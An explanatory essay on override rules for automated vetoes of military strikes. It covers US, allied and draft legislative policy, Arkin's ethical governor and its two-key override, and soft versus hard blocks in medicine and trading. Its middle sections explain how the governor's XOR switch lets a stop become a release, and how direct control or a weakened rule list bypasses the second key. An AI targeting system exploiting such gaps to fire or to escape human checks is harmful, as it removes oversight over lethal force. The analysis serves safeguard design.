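# Who may override a machine veto of a strike: authority, keys, records and review

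## What a machine veto does and what it means to override it

A machine veto is an automated decision that blocks a strike a human has ordered or approved. An override is a human act that lets the strike proceed anyway. Armed forces already use software to pick out targets, match weapons to them and forecast the damage, and an obvious next step is to have such software block a strike when the forecast looks bad. The difficulty is deciding who may lift the block, whether anyone else must agree, how long they have, and what record they must leave.

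Suppose a commander approves an air strike on an enemy command post. Just before release, the software compares the aim point and the weapon's blast radius with its map of protected sites, finds a clinic within that radius, and withholds release. The clinic may be full of patients, it may have closed a year ago, or its coordinates may be wrong. The commander's staff may also have known about the clinic, estimated the likely harm and judged the strike lawful. The screen looks the same in each case. Someone now has to decide whether to abandon the strike, delay it or let it go ahead. The obvious candidate is the commander who approved it, but the commander also has the most reason to think the machine is wrong.

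### From target to release

The steps go roughly in the following order, though their names vary between countries and several run at once in a hurried strike.

1. Target development comes first. Analysts identify a possible target, work out what it is and what it does for the enemy, and compare it with the no-strike list, a register of places the force must not attack. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes a warning from the US Joint Chiefs that careless work here can, in extreme cases, do strategic harm. An automated check at this step would keep a site off the target list before anyone had planned a strike on it.
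2. A military lawyer advises. The lawyer asks whether the target is a military one (distinction), whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage (proportionality), and whether the force has done what it feasibly can to verify the target and spare civilians (precaution). Motherboard, a technology news site, quoted the Joint Chiefs' targeting manual on proportionality: incidental harm is lawful so long as it is not excessive for the advantage expected. So a clinic inside the blast area does not settle the matter by itself. Software can readily check whether a building is on a list. Judging what is excessive is a much taller order.
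3. Staff produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian objects. Its size often fixes how senior the approving commander must be. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026), an instruction for targeting units, places this work inside target development, so the estimate may be out of date by the time anyone acts on it. A check could compare the estimate with a fixed limit, or rerun it on fresh data.
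4. The engagement authority, the commander entitled to approve this particular strike, says yes or no. This can be quick. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander with ninety seconds to authorise a strike and a legal officer with thirty of those seconds to give advice.
5. The crew or operator releases the weapon.

A block during the first three steps applies to a proposal, and staff have time to dispute it. Once the engagement authority has approved the strike, a block goes against an order, which makes it a machine veto in the full sense. Such a veto can come between approval and release, or in flight if the weapon can still turn away. A late veto can draw on the most recent information, but it leaves the least time to check whether the machine is right.

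### Why overrides and stops need different rules

A stop is a human act that halts a strike the machine would allow. People often use "override" both for a stop and for overruling a machine's veto. The main American policy on the subject, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses the word for a stop. Its glossary describes weapons that operators supervise and can "override", meaning that the operator can intervene and end the engagement. A rule about vetoes that borrows the word in this sense would cover stops instead.

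After a mistaken stop, the commander can often order the strike again an hour later, though sometimes the target has gone. A mistaken override may kill people unlawfully, and nobody can undo that. It therefore makes sense to let almost anyone stop a strike, with one action and no explanation, but to allow an override only under certain conditions.

The case for making strikes easy to stop and vetoes hard to override is strongest for planned attacks, where waiting does little harm, and weakest in self-defence. If an operator wrongly stops a system that is defending a ship, the incoming missile may kill the crew. The Department of Defense directive exempts certain supervised defensive systems from its most senior weapons review, provided they protect bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attack and fire on equipment rather than people.

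A veto also affects how the commander's decision is judged afterwards. The law judges an attack by what a reasonable commander would have done, a standard The Cove treats as common ground among the allied policies it compares. Neither a veto nor its absence settles whether a strike is lawful. But a veto gives the commander information, so a commander who overrides it cannot later claim not to have known about the clinic it flagged.

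### The two errors

Every override rule trades one error against another. People can leave a mistaken veto in place and prevent a lawful strike, or they can commit a wrongful override by lifting a correct veto, and the weapon then hits the people the veto was protecting.

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, gives an example of the harm needless blocking can do. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, he recalled that early in the war in Afghanistan, a four-star general had to approve every bomb. Restrictive rules of engagement, the orders stating when and how a force may use weapons, once led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Deptula asks how many people died as a result, a question nobody can answer. The restriction came from human policy,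 not software, but a wrong machine veto that nobody lifts would produce the same kind of loss.

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces hit a girls' school by mistake, a recent example of the harm done by a strike that should have been blocked. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the school was labeled a military facility, reportedly because the data were old. Global Security Review adds that human operators validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews, and that the system probably relied on outdated intelligence about a school next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. A machine veto using the same outdated data would not have triggered, so rules on overriding it would not have helped. An automated check adds protection only where its data are newer than, or independent of, the data used to approve the strike.

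A force could avoid all wrongful overrides by forbidding overrides, just as it could avoid all unintended killing by never shooting. For autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and it expressly says this does not mean "never engaging targets".

The balance between wrongful overrides and wrong vetoes left in place depends heavily on how accurate the veto is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 vetoes are right and 20 are wrong, and that the person deciding whether to override them judges correctly nine times in ten. That person lifts 18 of the 20 wrong vetoes and 8 of the 80 right ones, so 8 of 26 overrides, nearly a third, are wrongful. If instead 20 vetoes are right and 80 are wrong, the same person lifts 72 wrong vetoes and 2 right ones. Fewer than 3 per cent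 of the overrides are then wrongful, but 8 wrong vetoes remain in place.

Overrides thus become more dangerous as the veto becomes more accurate, because fewer vetoes should be lifted. Requiring stronger proof before an override helps, but it also blocks some justified overrides. In the first example, it might cut wrongful overrides from 8 to 3 and justified ones from 18 to 12. Choosing sensibly between those outcomes requires an error rate for the veto, measured under conditions similar to those in which it will be used.

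### What armed forces have disclosed

Nearly all public accounts of military AI are about systems that recommend. The best known is Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how a commander identifies a target and selects the forces and weapons to hit it by clicking on a screen. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe a demonstration in which a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. In *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Schogol (2026) reports that Stanley stated under oath that US forces used AI against Iran to deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, which averages about one target every three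 minutes.

None of these accounts describes software that can refuse a commander's order to fire, and neither does Directive 3000.09 or the survey of allied policy in The Cove. Such software could still exist in secret. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials had repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through review under the directive, and a check in fire-control software would attract less notice than a new weapon.

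Senior officers' public statements weigh against a binding veto. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote the US admiral Brad Cooper promising in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot. Taken literally, the promise about what not to shoot rules out a block that no human can lift. Deptula told Schogol that the important distinction is between AI that supports the sequence of finding and striking a target and AI that controls it. A machine veto doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it can prevent a strike but never cause one.

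Some research proposals come closer to a machine veto. Australian researchers proposed "minimally-just autonomy" in 2018, which The Cove summarises as an ethical floor requiring a targeting system to learn to avoid striking protected objects and people who signal surrender. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin went further and designed a system that can withhold fire and has its own override procedure. The Cove itself suggests a milder measure, flagging AI-recommended targets whose underlying data are suspect. The strike could still proceed, and the flag would change only the paperwork and what triggers a later review.

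### What the American rules cover

Under Directive 3000.09, weapons should let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop", meaning that a human selects the targets. But people who worked on the 2023 revision wrote in War on the Rocks that it is a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop at the tactical level. The directive's text supports their account, because it includes an approval process for weapons that select and engage targets without further human action.

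The dispute matters less for vetoes than it seems. A rule that keeps a human in the loop requires human approval for every strike, but it leaves open whether that approval is enough. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that it is, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A machine veto is one possible response to that doubt.

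One clause of the Department of Defense directive comes close to describing a machine veto. It requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits their commanders intended. A weapon that cannot do so must either end the engagement or obtain "additional operator input" before continuing. An operator can override the block only in the second case. The directive does not specify which option a designer should choose, how senior the operator must be, or what anyone must record. The clause also covers only weapon systems, so it would probably apply to a veto inside a guided munition but probably not to the same veto inside planning software.

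The directive contains one rule for setting aside a safeguard, though that safeguard is a human review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review of a new autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver. American policy has no published rule that similarly specifies who may override a machine veto of a strike, on what grounds, and whom they must notify.

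On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by September 3) and to review it every year afterwards. The Pentagon does not seem to have published the new version. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a December 2 report on the Pentagon's new headquarters for drones and robots, does not mention a revised directive, though that is weak evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice does not go to the public. For now, the January 2023 text is the one to work from.

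Two parts of NSPM-11 bear on vetoes indirectly. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that contracts must ensure no company can prevent the use of a national security AI system, disable it or materially modify it. A veto would conflict with that requirement if only the supplier could lift it, but not if the armed force controlled it. The memorandum also asks that AI systems be controllable, which *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. The description does not distinguish between stopping a machine that is about to fire and overruling one that has blocked a strike, and corrective action could mean either. CSIS wants the updated directive to cover software that selects targets as well as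 the weapons that hit them. Software that only blocks strikes would still fall outside that wider definition, which is based on selecting and engaging targets.

Joint targeting doctrine, the military's common guide to the approval steps described above, also changed in 2026. Bloomberg first reported that the Pentagon had approved a new version in April without publishing it. According to Amoussou's summary of that report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), the existing rules assume that a human operator starts each action, while the new text envisages AI starting some steps under human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select or strike targets on their own. Outsiders cannot tell whether the doctrine covers a machine's refusal. The Air Force reissued its own targeting doctrine on May 1 with updates from the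 joint version. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists 50 revised definitions and new requirements on reducing civilian harm, but its summary of the changes mentions no automated block.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on June 10, goes into more detail. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists what it would require of autonomous weapons and military AI: human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. Nearly all of these requirements concern a human stopping a machine. However, an operator who can take manual control could perhaps also fire after the machine has blocked a strike, and the summary gives no conditions for doing so. The records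 would cover why the machine chose a target, but not necessarily why it refused one.

The House committee's version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon, but it may cover more systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes House wording on systems that influence decisions about force, including those for planning, target development and engagement recommendations. Veto software plausibly belongs on that list. Liang described an uncertain path to final passage in the summer of 2026, so these provisions are proposals, and anyone relying on them should check the final act.

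### British, Australian and NATO wording

The Cove sets out the allied policies. British policy, in a defence publication of November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". Australia's policy of March 2026 requires that military AI be lawful, follow values-based principles and have proportionate controls. NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. These policies describe how much human involvement is expected, but none specifies who may lift a machine's block. This gap could matter most in coalitions, because The Cove observes that Australian commanders in practice work to whatever standard a partner has built into the targeting tool. An Australian officer could therefore face a block based on American rules during a strike for which the officer is accountable under Australian law.

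## The override procedure in Arkin's ethical governor

No published policy sets out how to lift a machine's block on a strike, but an American research project did so in 2009. Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, funded by the US Army Research Office, built a prototype "ethical governor", software that checks each shot an armed robot is about to take and can withhold it. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of such systems, researchers generally credit Arkin's team with the first working example of a machine that reasons explicitly about ethics. The override procedure appears in a companion paper by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, which describes a "responsibility advisor", the part of the system that briefs operators before a mission and handles overrides. The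 procedure takes up little more than a page and one small table, but it answers most of the questions a real rule would have to answer, although it gets some of them wrong.

### How the governor blocks a shot

The governor sits between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the robot's weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give the order of its checks:

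1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No forbidding constraint may apply. Forbidding constraints encode prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, such as the ban on attacking hospitals.
3. At least one obligating constraint must apply. Obligating constraints come from the rules of engagement and state which targets the robot has to engage on this mission. It is not enough that a shot is allowed.
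4. The governor searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians. If every option does too much harm for the target's importance, it blocks the shot.

The governor sets a variable called permission-to-fire to true when a shot passes every check. If a shot fails, the variable stays false, the operator receives a notice naming the failed constraint, and the robot's planning software looks for another course of action. The governor repeats the checks on every processing cycle, so permission can change within moments.

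A constraint meant to protect cultural sites shows how a mistaken veto could arise. Its text forbids attacks on cultural property, but its logical form blocks a shot whenever the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. It would therefore block some strikes that the written rule allows, because it protects everything near the landmark as well as the landmark itself.

The governor mostly blocks shots that the robot's own software has proposed, on a mission that people authorised in advance. This is not quite a machine veto of a strike, because nobody ordered that particular shot. The steps of the override also apply to a strike that a commander has already approved, but the operator may be less willing to accept a refusal in that case.

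### The steps from refusal to release

Arkin and colleagues describe the following steps, though they do not fix the exact order of the second and third:

1. The screen lists every prohibition the shot would violate, with an explanation and any available expert opinion on similar cases. The operator can go as far down as the text of the relevant law.
2. The operator acknowledges each violation and checks it off. The operator may lift one constraint and leave the others in force.
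3. Two people enter coded authorisations. Ideally they are the operator and the operator's immediate superior.
4. The system logs the override and at once notifies higher authorities, who review it afterwards. It also sends a message to legal counsel, both within the US military and at "International Authorities".
5. The system goes on checking the shot and shows the operator any violations, even though it no longer blocks them.

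Once the governor is overridden, Arkin and colleagues regard the robot as an extension of the soldier, and the people who authorised the override accept all responsibility for the robot's actions.

The second step is the best part of the design. If an operator lifts the rule about cultural landmarks because the map is wrong, the rule about hospitals still applies. The third step is less clear. The operator has to read and check off the violations, but Arkin and colleagues do not say whether the superior sees the same screen. A superior who only enters a code approves the override without judging the violations. If the rule is meant to require a second judgment, both people should have to read the same explanation.

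The notice in the fourth step is partly a deterrent. Arkin and colleagues expect operators to think harder if they know that news of a possibly illegal use of force will go straight to people with power over them. Arkin and colleagues do not name the international authorities, and it is hard to imagine an armed force agreeing to send such a message abroad automatically in the middle of an operation. The deterrent would also affect an operator with good grounds for an override, since the same message goes out either way.

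The screen also doesn't cover every reason for a block. It lists violated prohibitions, but the governor can also block a shot because the robot's identification of the target is too uncertain, and then there may be no prohibition to check off. In that case, the operator needs to see how uncertain the identification is and why. Anyone who adapts the procedure should design a separate screen for each reason the software can block a shot.

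### Where the two keys come from

The two authorisations adapt a precept from the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). Design Safety Precept 15 (DSP-15) requires at least two independent, validated messages in the proper sequence before an unmanned system fires. One message arms the weapon and the other fires it. Each must result from a separate action by "the authorized entity(ies)", and they should not both originate on the launching platform.

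The bracketed plural lets one operator send both messages. An authorised entity need not be a person, since the Department's definition includes a "control element". In one of its examples, a satellite-navigation lock on a drone prevents arming until the drone reaches a selected area, and the fire command comes from somewhere else. The aim is to prevent a single failure, such as a faulty circuit or a slip of the hand, from both arming and firing a weapon.

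Arkin and colleagues changed the precept so that the messages must come from two different command entities and neither may originate on the robot's platform. DSP-15 guards against unintended firing, whereas the override version guards against someone deliberately firing when they should not. Two officers working from the same intelligence on the same mission can easily make the same mistake, while two separate circuits rarely fail at the same moment. Experience with DSP-15 is therefore little evidence of how well a second human key would prevent wrongful overrides.

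One operator can stop a strike alone by withdrawing permission to fire from the console, without reading an explanation first. Arkin and colleagues compare this to an emergency stop. Requiring a second key would defeat the purpose, because an operator who saw a child walk into view would have to find a superior before stopping the strike. The Department of Defense's guide similarly calls for a way to abort operations, gives a kill switch as an example, and suggests that on test ranges several operators might each need the power to cease fire.

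### Breaking a rule and correcting a mistake

Arkin and colleagues take their grounds for an override from the philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, which describes four ways of treating the laws of war. People can ignore them under the pressure of a utilitarian argument, let them erode because the cause feels urgent, keep them whatever the consequences, or override them only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". Arkin and colleagues want the robot always to keep the laws, but they would potentially allow an override in the catastrophe case if only humans make the decision.

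For Walzer, even a justified override leaves the victims' rights intact, and whoever orders it must accept the guilt. This very demanding standard fits poorly with the rest of the procedure. Arkin and colleagues assign the decision to "a human commander or statesman", but their two keys ideally belong to an operator and that operator's immediate superior. People at that level will seldom be able to judge whether a catastrophe is imminent.

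The catastrophe standard also doesn't cover the most ordinary reason for an override, that the software's information is wrong. If the software vetoes a strike because of a clinic that has closed, a commander who overrides the veto violates no patient's rights and needs no catastrophe to justify the strike. Yet that commander would still have to acknowledge a violation of the laws of war on Arkin's screen, just as a commander who knew the clinic was full would.

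A workable procedure needs to separate these claims. Someone who says the veto is mistaken should have to produce evidence about the building, which a fairly junior officer may be able to check. Someone who accepts the facts but judges the civilian harm proportionate is making a legal judgment, which calls for a lawyer and the engagement authority. Someone who concedes that the strike is unlawful but wants it anyway is relying on Walzer. Most forces would presumably refuse that request, and any that allowed it would have to send it far up the chain of command.

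Arkin and colleagues generally recommend against using the override, and add that "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design". Omitting it would prevent operators from using it to break the law, and the system could then err only on the side of not firing.

That advice is sound if nearly every override would be a violation, but much weaker if the software often misreads the scene. In their later overview, Arkin and colleagues assume that targets are identified accurately, and concede that in most situations this was then beyond the state of the art. Leaving out the override makes more sense for a robot that chooses its own shots, because a commander can still order a strike by other means. The commander may not have that option if the veto applies to every strike the force plans.

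### What the feasibility test covered

In their published test, Arkin and colleagues examined whether the responsibility advisor told users about a mission's obligations and prohibitions before the mission began; they did not test overrides. An experimenter played a naive user who logged in and tried to set up a mission.

The first of two scenarios was based on a 2006 news report about Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The advisor correctly gave the instruction to fire on such targets but not near cultural property. The second was based on video of an Apache helicopter crew that fired on three fighters, killed two, and was then told to kill the wounded survivor. The advisor displayed the rules on prisoners and the wounded that would apply to a drone on a similar mission.

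So the software displayed the right text to one of the people running the test. Nobody measured whether the text changed anyone's decision or had to tell a correct veto from a mistaken one. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army Research Office, lists a video of an operator interface for the governor. The listing documents an interface but gives no error rates for the people using it.

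Like Arkin's project, more recent work can test the software around a human decision without testing the decision itself. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) evaluated a gate that makes robots wait for human approval before risky actions. The gate stopped every unapproved high-risk request, but a computer generated the approvals at random, and the study left human judgment to future work.

### A stop that can release the weapon

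Arkin and colleagues set out the effect of an override in a four-row table:

| Governor's setting | Operator override | Final setting | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | The block stands |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | The operator commands fire despite the block |
| Fire | No | Can fire | The system is obliged to fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire | The operator withdraws permission |

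The rule behind the table is an exclusive OR, usually written XOR. The final setting is "can fire" when exactly one of the two inputs is true:

final = governor XOR override

Each row is sensible by itself, but a problem arises when the governor changes its setting while an override is in force. This can happen because the governor repeats its checks on every cycle. Arkin and colleagues do not discuss this case. This analysis assumes that an override stays set until someone clears it, as one would expect of an emergency stop.

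Suppose the governor permits a shot at a truck. The operator sees children beside it and presses stop, which puts the system in the fourth row, where the weapon cannot fire. A second later the robot's sensors detect the children, and the governor changes its setting to "do not fire". The operator's override is still on, so this change moves the system to the second row, where the final setting is "can fire", even though the operator's command and the governor's new setting were both meant to prevent the shot.

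The same sequence bypasses the second human key. An override that releases a weapon requires two people, a list of violations and a notice to higher authorities, while a stop requires only one person and no prior explanation. If a stop can turn into a release when the governor changes its setting, one person can release a weapon by accident, or could do so on purpose by pressing stop early and waiting.

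The table can also block a shot that should be allowed. Suppose two people properly release a blocked shot, and fresh data then lead the governor to permit it. Both inputs are now true, so the weapon cannot fire. If the target is a vehicle about to attack friendly troops, this failure could also lead to deaths.

Clearing the override whenever the governor changes its setting would not solve the problem. The operator's stop would be cleared when the governor blocked the shot, and the weapon could fire if the governor later permitted the shot again. The underlying mistake is to use one switch, which reverses the governor's current setting, for two different commands, "fire" and "do not fire".

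A safer design uses two separate inputs:

final = (governor OR release) AND NOT stop

A stop now blocks the weapon whatever the other inputs are, and a release permits a shot whether or not the governor later agrees. The two rules differ in the cases where the governor changes its setting:

| Sequence | XOR rule | Separate release and stop |
|---|---|---|
| An operator stops a permitted shot | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
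| The governor then blocks the same shot | Can fire | Cannot fire |
| Two people release a blocked shot | Can fire | Can fire |
| The governor then permits the same shot | Cannot fire | Can fire |

The formula should also limit each release to one target and a short time, or permission to hit one truck could carry over to the next. The release should cover only the violations that both people saw. If they lift the cemetery rule and an ambulance then arrives, the new violation should block the shot again. Arkin's check-off procedure comes close to this because it lifts constraints one at a time, but a single override switch lifts them all together. A stop should cancel any release in force, so that clearing the stop does not restore the release.

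The Department of Defense guide already covered some of this. It recommends considering a time of validity for arm and fire commands, and it warns about race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two messages arrives first. It also describes a drone that receives a command to fire, loses its radio link, heads for home and then regains contact. This raises the question of whether the drone would then carry out the old command, and the same question applies to an override with no expiry.

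### One person in direct control

The operator can also get around the two keys by taking direct control of the robot. Arkin and colleagues advise a "two-trigger" pull if the operator is about to fire in violation of a constraint. The first pull brings up a short warning, after which the operator may fire. In the procedure for direct control, they mention no second person, no check-off for each violation and no code from a superior.

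Arkin and colleagues do not require two people to agree before an operator gets direct control. They do say that an override turns the robot into an extension of the soldier, so perhaps direct control comes only after two people have agreed, which would make the second trigger pull harmless. But they also suggest that the advisor could serve robots that a human steers remotely. On such a robot, one person could do with a second trigger pull what otherwise takes two people. This case is also the closest to a machine veto, because a human has chosen the shot.

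A rule can close this gap by applying the requirement to the weapon's release, regardless of who is steering. An operator could freely take control to move or stop the robot, but firing while a block is in force would count as an override and require the same second key and notice. Defensive fire might need an exception, which the rule should state explicitly so that nobody has to use manual control as a workaround.

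### Objections to the governor that bear on overrides

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 critique, asks how anyone can ensure that the robot and its governor tell soldiers from civilians when fighters wear no uniforms. Arkin and colleagues reply that machines could eventually do better than people, with more sensors, faster processing and data from many vantage points. Even if they are right, the override procedure only gives people a way to challenge mistaken vetoes. When the governor mistakenly permits a strike, it gives no warning or list of violations and requires no second key, so the only remaining protection is an operator who notices the mistake and presses stop.

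*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) objects that the governor may block a wide range of legitimate attacks and make the weapon useless to an army, but it offers no measurements. Arkin's team intended the governor to be a bottleneck that forces a second opinion before lethal action. But if crews find that most blocks are wrong, they will often want overrides, and a procedure meant for catastrophes would become routine.

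Frequent overrides would bring back the slow erosion that Walzer described, which the governor is poorly equipped to detect. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that systems of this kind judge single actions or short plans, and proposes a running measure of how far a machine's behaviour has drifted from acceptable conduct. A similar measure could track how people use overrides. If a unit overrode the same hospital rule twenty times in a month, each override might look defensible, but together they would suggest that the rule is bad or that the unit has stopped taking it seriously.

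Another objection, made by the philosopher Matthias (2011) in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, is that the comparison with a steam-engine governor hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to limit its speed, but an army may want to take exactly the shot that its robot's governor forbids. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, that the military writes the rules of engagement itself, in secret, and has no interest in impartial rules that might sometimes favour the enemy. Matthias wanted independent outsiders to build the moral software.

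Because of the conflict of interest, the second key is less independent than it looks, since both keyholders belong to the force that wants the strike. If that force also controls the list of prohibitions, it can weaken the list before the mission so that the system never blocks the strike and no override notice is sent. Arkin's design partly addresses this by making whoever writes a constraint accept responsibility for it and by requiring two keys to change the stored laws of war. A rule on overrides should also cover such edits, because deleting a prohibition has the same effect as overriding it for every future strike.

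Matthias also thinks the governor leaves no room for conscience and dissent, and told Reisener and Lehr that human soldiers can refuse immoral orders. Arkin and colleagues answer "an unequivocal yes" when asked whether a robot may refuse an unethical order. In an online survey that Arkin summarised for the Army, 59 per cent of respondents agreed, though the typical respondent was a young, well-educated man who liked technology. An override takes the right to refuse away from the robot, so dissent can survive only if the second keyholder is free to refuse without being penalised.

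Arkin's broadest reply is that a machine need only behave better than soldiers do. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants and just under 10 per cent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. If those figures are a reason to let software restrain soldiers, they are also a reason to be wary of letting soldiers override it, which fits Arkin's inclination to leave the override out. But the survey covers the conduct of troops under stress in general, not how often an operator and a superior who could see the violated rules on screen would release a strike that the software was right to block.

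## Choosing between hard and soft vetoes

Vetoes range from one that nobody can override, which Arkin leaned towards, to a warning that an operator can dismiss with a click. A force can choose differently for each rule, forbidding overrides for one and allowing them freely for another. The right choice depends on how often the machine is wrong about that rule, how well people can tell when it is wrong, and how bad each mistake would be.

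### From a warning to an absolute block

Hospitals already grade their automated blocks in this way. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit*, a review of ways to cut needless tests, distinguishes "soft stops" that a clinician can pass freely, soft stops that need a written reason, and "hard stops" that block the order altogether. For strikes it is worth dividing the hard ones again, according to whether anyone at all can lift them. Suppose once more that the software has found a clinic inside the blast area:

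1. With a warning, the operator reads about the clinic and clicks to continue. This catches slips, such as a mistyped coordinate or a clinic nobody had noticed. If the machine is wrong, the warning costs a few seconds. It does little to restrain someone who has already decided, or who stopped reading warnings weeks ago.
2. With a block that needs a stated reason, the operator has to write why the strike should go ahead. That forces a moment's thought and gives a reviewer something to read later. A wrong block costs perhaps a minute, but people under pressure learn which phrases get them through.
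3. With a block that only a distant authority can lift, the unit has to persuade someone outside it. A crew that has talked itself into a bad strike can no longer release it alone. A wrong block now costs however long it takes to reach that authority, and the target may drive away in the meantime. If the radio link fails, nobody can lift the block.
4. With a block that nobody can lift, there are no wrongful overrides. When the machine is wrong, the force loses the strike unless it corrects the data or attacks by some other means.

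The first two are soft vetoes and the last two are hard.

### How people treat soft vetoes

Most of the evidence on soft vetoes comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors when two drugs interact dangerously. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of these alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

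If most alerts are irrelevant, a good doctor will override most of them, so a high override rate does not by itself show that doctors are careless. The share of overrides that were mistakes is a more useful measure, but it ranges from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent across studies. A force that copied a hospital-style warning into its strike software would not know where its own share fell in that range until it measured it.

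Asking for a reason is of limited help. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons were phrases like "Will monitor", from which a reviewer learns almost nothing. The military equivalent would be "target confirmed" or "risk accepted". A question with a factual answer is harder to dodge. The Cove suggests one for legal officers: can the force identify the target as lawful on evidence independent of the AI? If operators have to name that evidence, it will be clear whether they have any.

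Soft alerts change some decisions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, but judged most of the studies weak. Randomised trials, the stronger design, found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56). Most of the 69 studies used alerts that interrupt the doctor and require a response, and few measured what happened to patients.

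It is much less clear whether the alerts prevent harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies covering 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired change in prescribing, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.01 to 4.27, so the true effect could be almost nothing. The odds of harmful interactions fell by 14 per cent, which chance could easily explain. By analogy, a force cannot show that its warnings saved anyone just by reporting how many strikes its crews dropped after receiving them.

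A bank's trading error illustrates how a soft veto fails in practice. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and instead created orders worth $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm about £62 million between them. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what the trader saw:

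1. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for dollars. The trader then checked the order's size in a single field. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one, and the field showed minus 58,000,000. That was the figure the trader expected.
2. A pop-up listed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the software did not require anyone to scroll. One of the soft limits applied to the value of the whole basket, but its warning gave no value, because the market data were missing.
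3. The pop-up offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader pressed the first.
4. A last box gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 of the 711 alerts were hard blocks, shown in the same list as the soft ones. The hard blocks were the best available evidence that something had gone badly wrong, and they were easy to miss.

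The trading system had two design flaws that made things worse and that a strike system could repeat. The trader overrode more than 600 warnings with one click, whereas Arkin's procedure makes the operator check off each violation. The same missing data also undermined both the trader's own check and the warning that should have caught the mistake.

### What hard vetoes stop and what they cost

Citigroup's software also had hard blocks, which no trader could override. They checked the order for each company's shares separately and stopped any above $2 billion or 200 million shares. On the day of the error, they stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion in total and let the other 291 through. Later controls suspended most of those as they began to trade. The trader noticed the error and cancelled about 14 minutes after placing the orders. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across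 Europe, and it lost $48 million.

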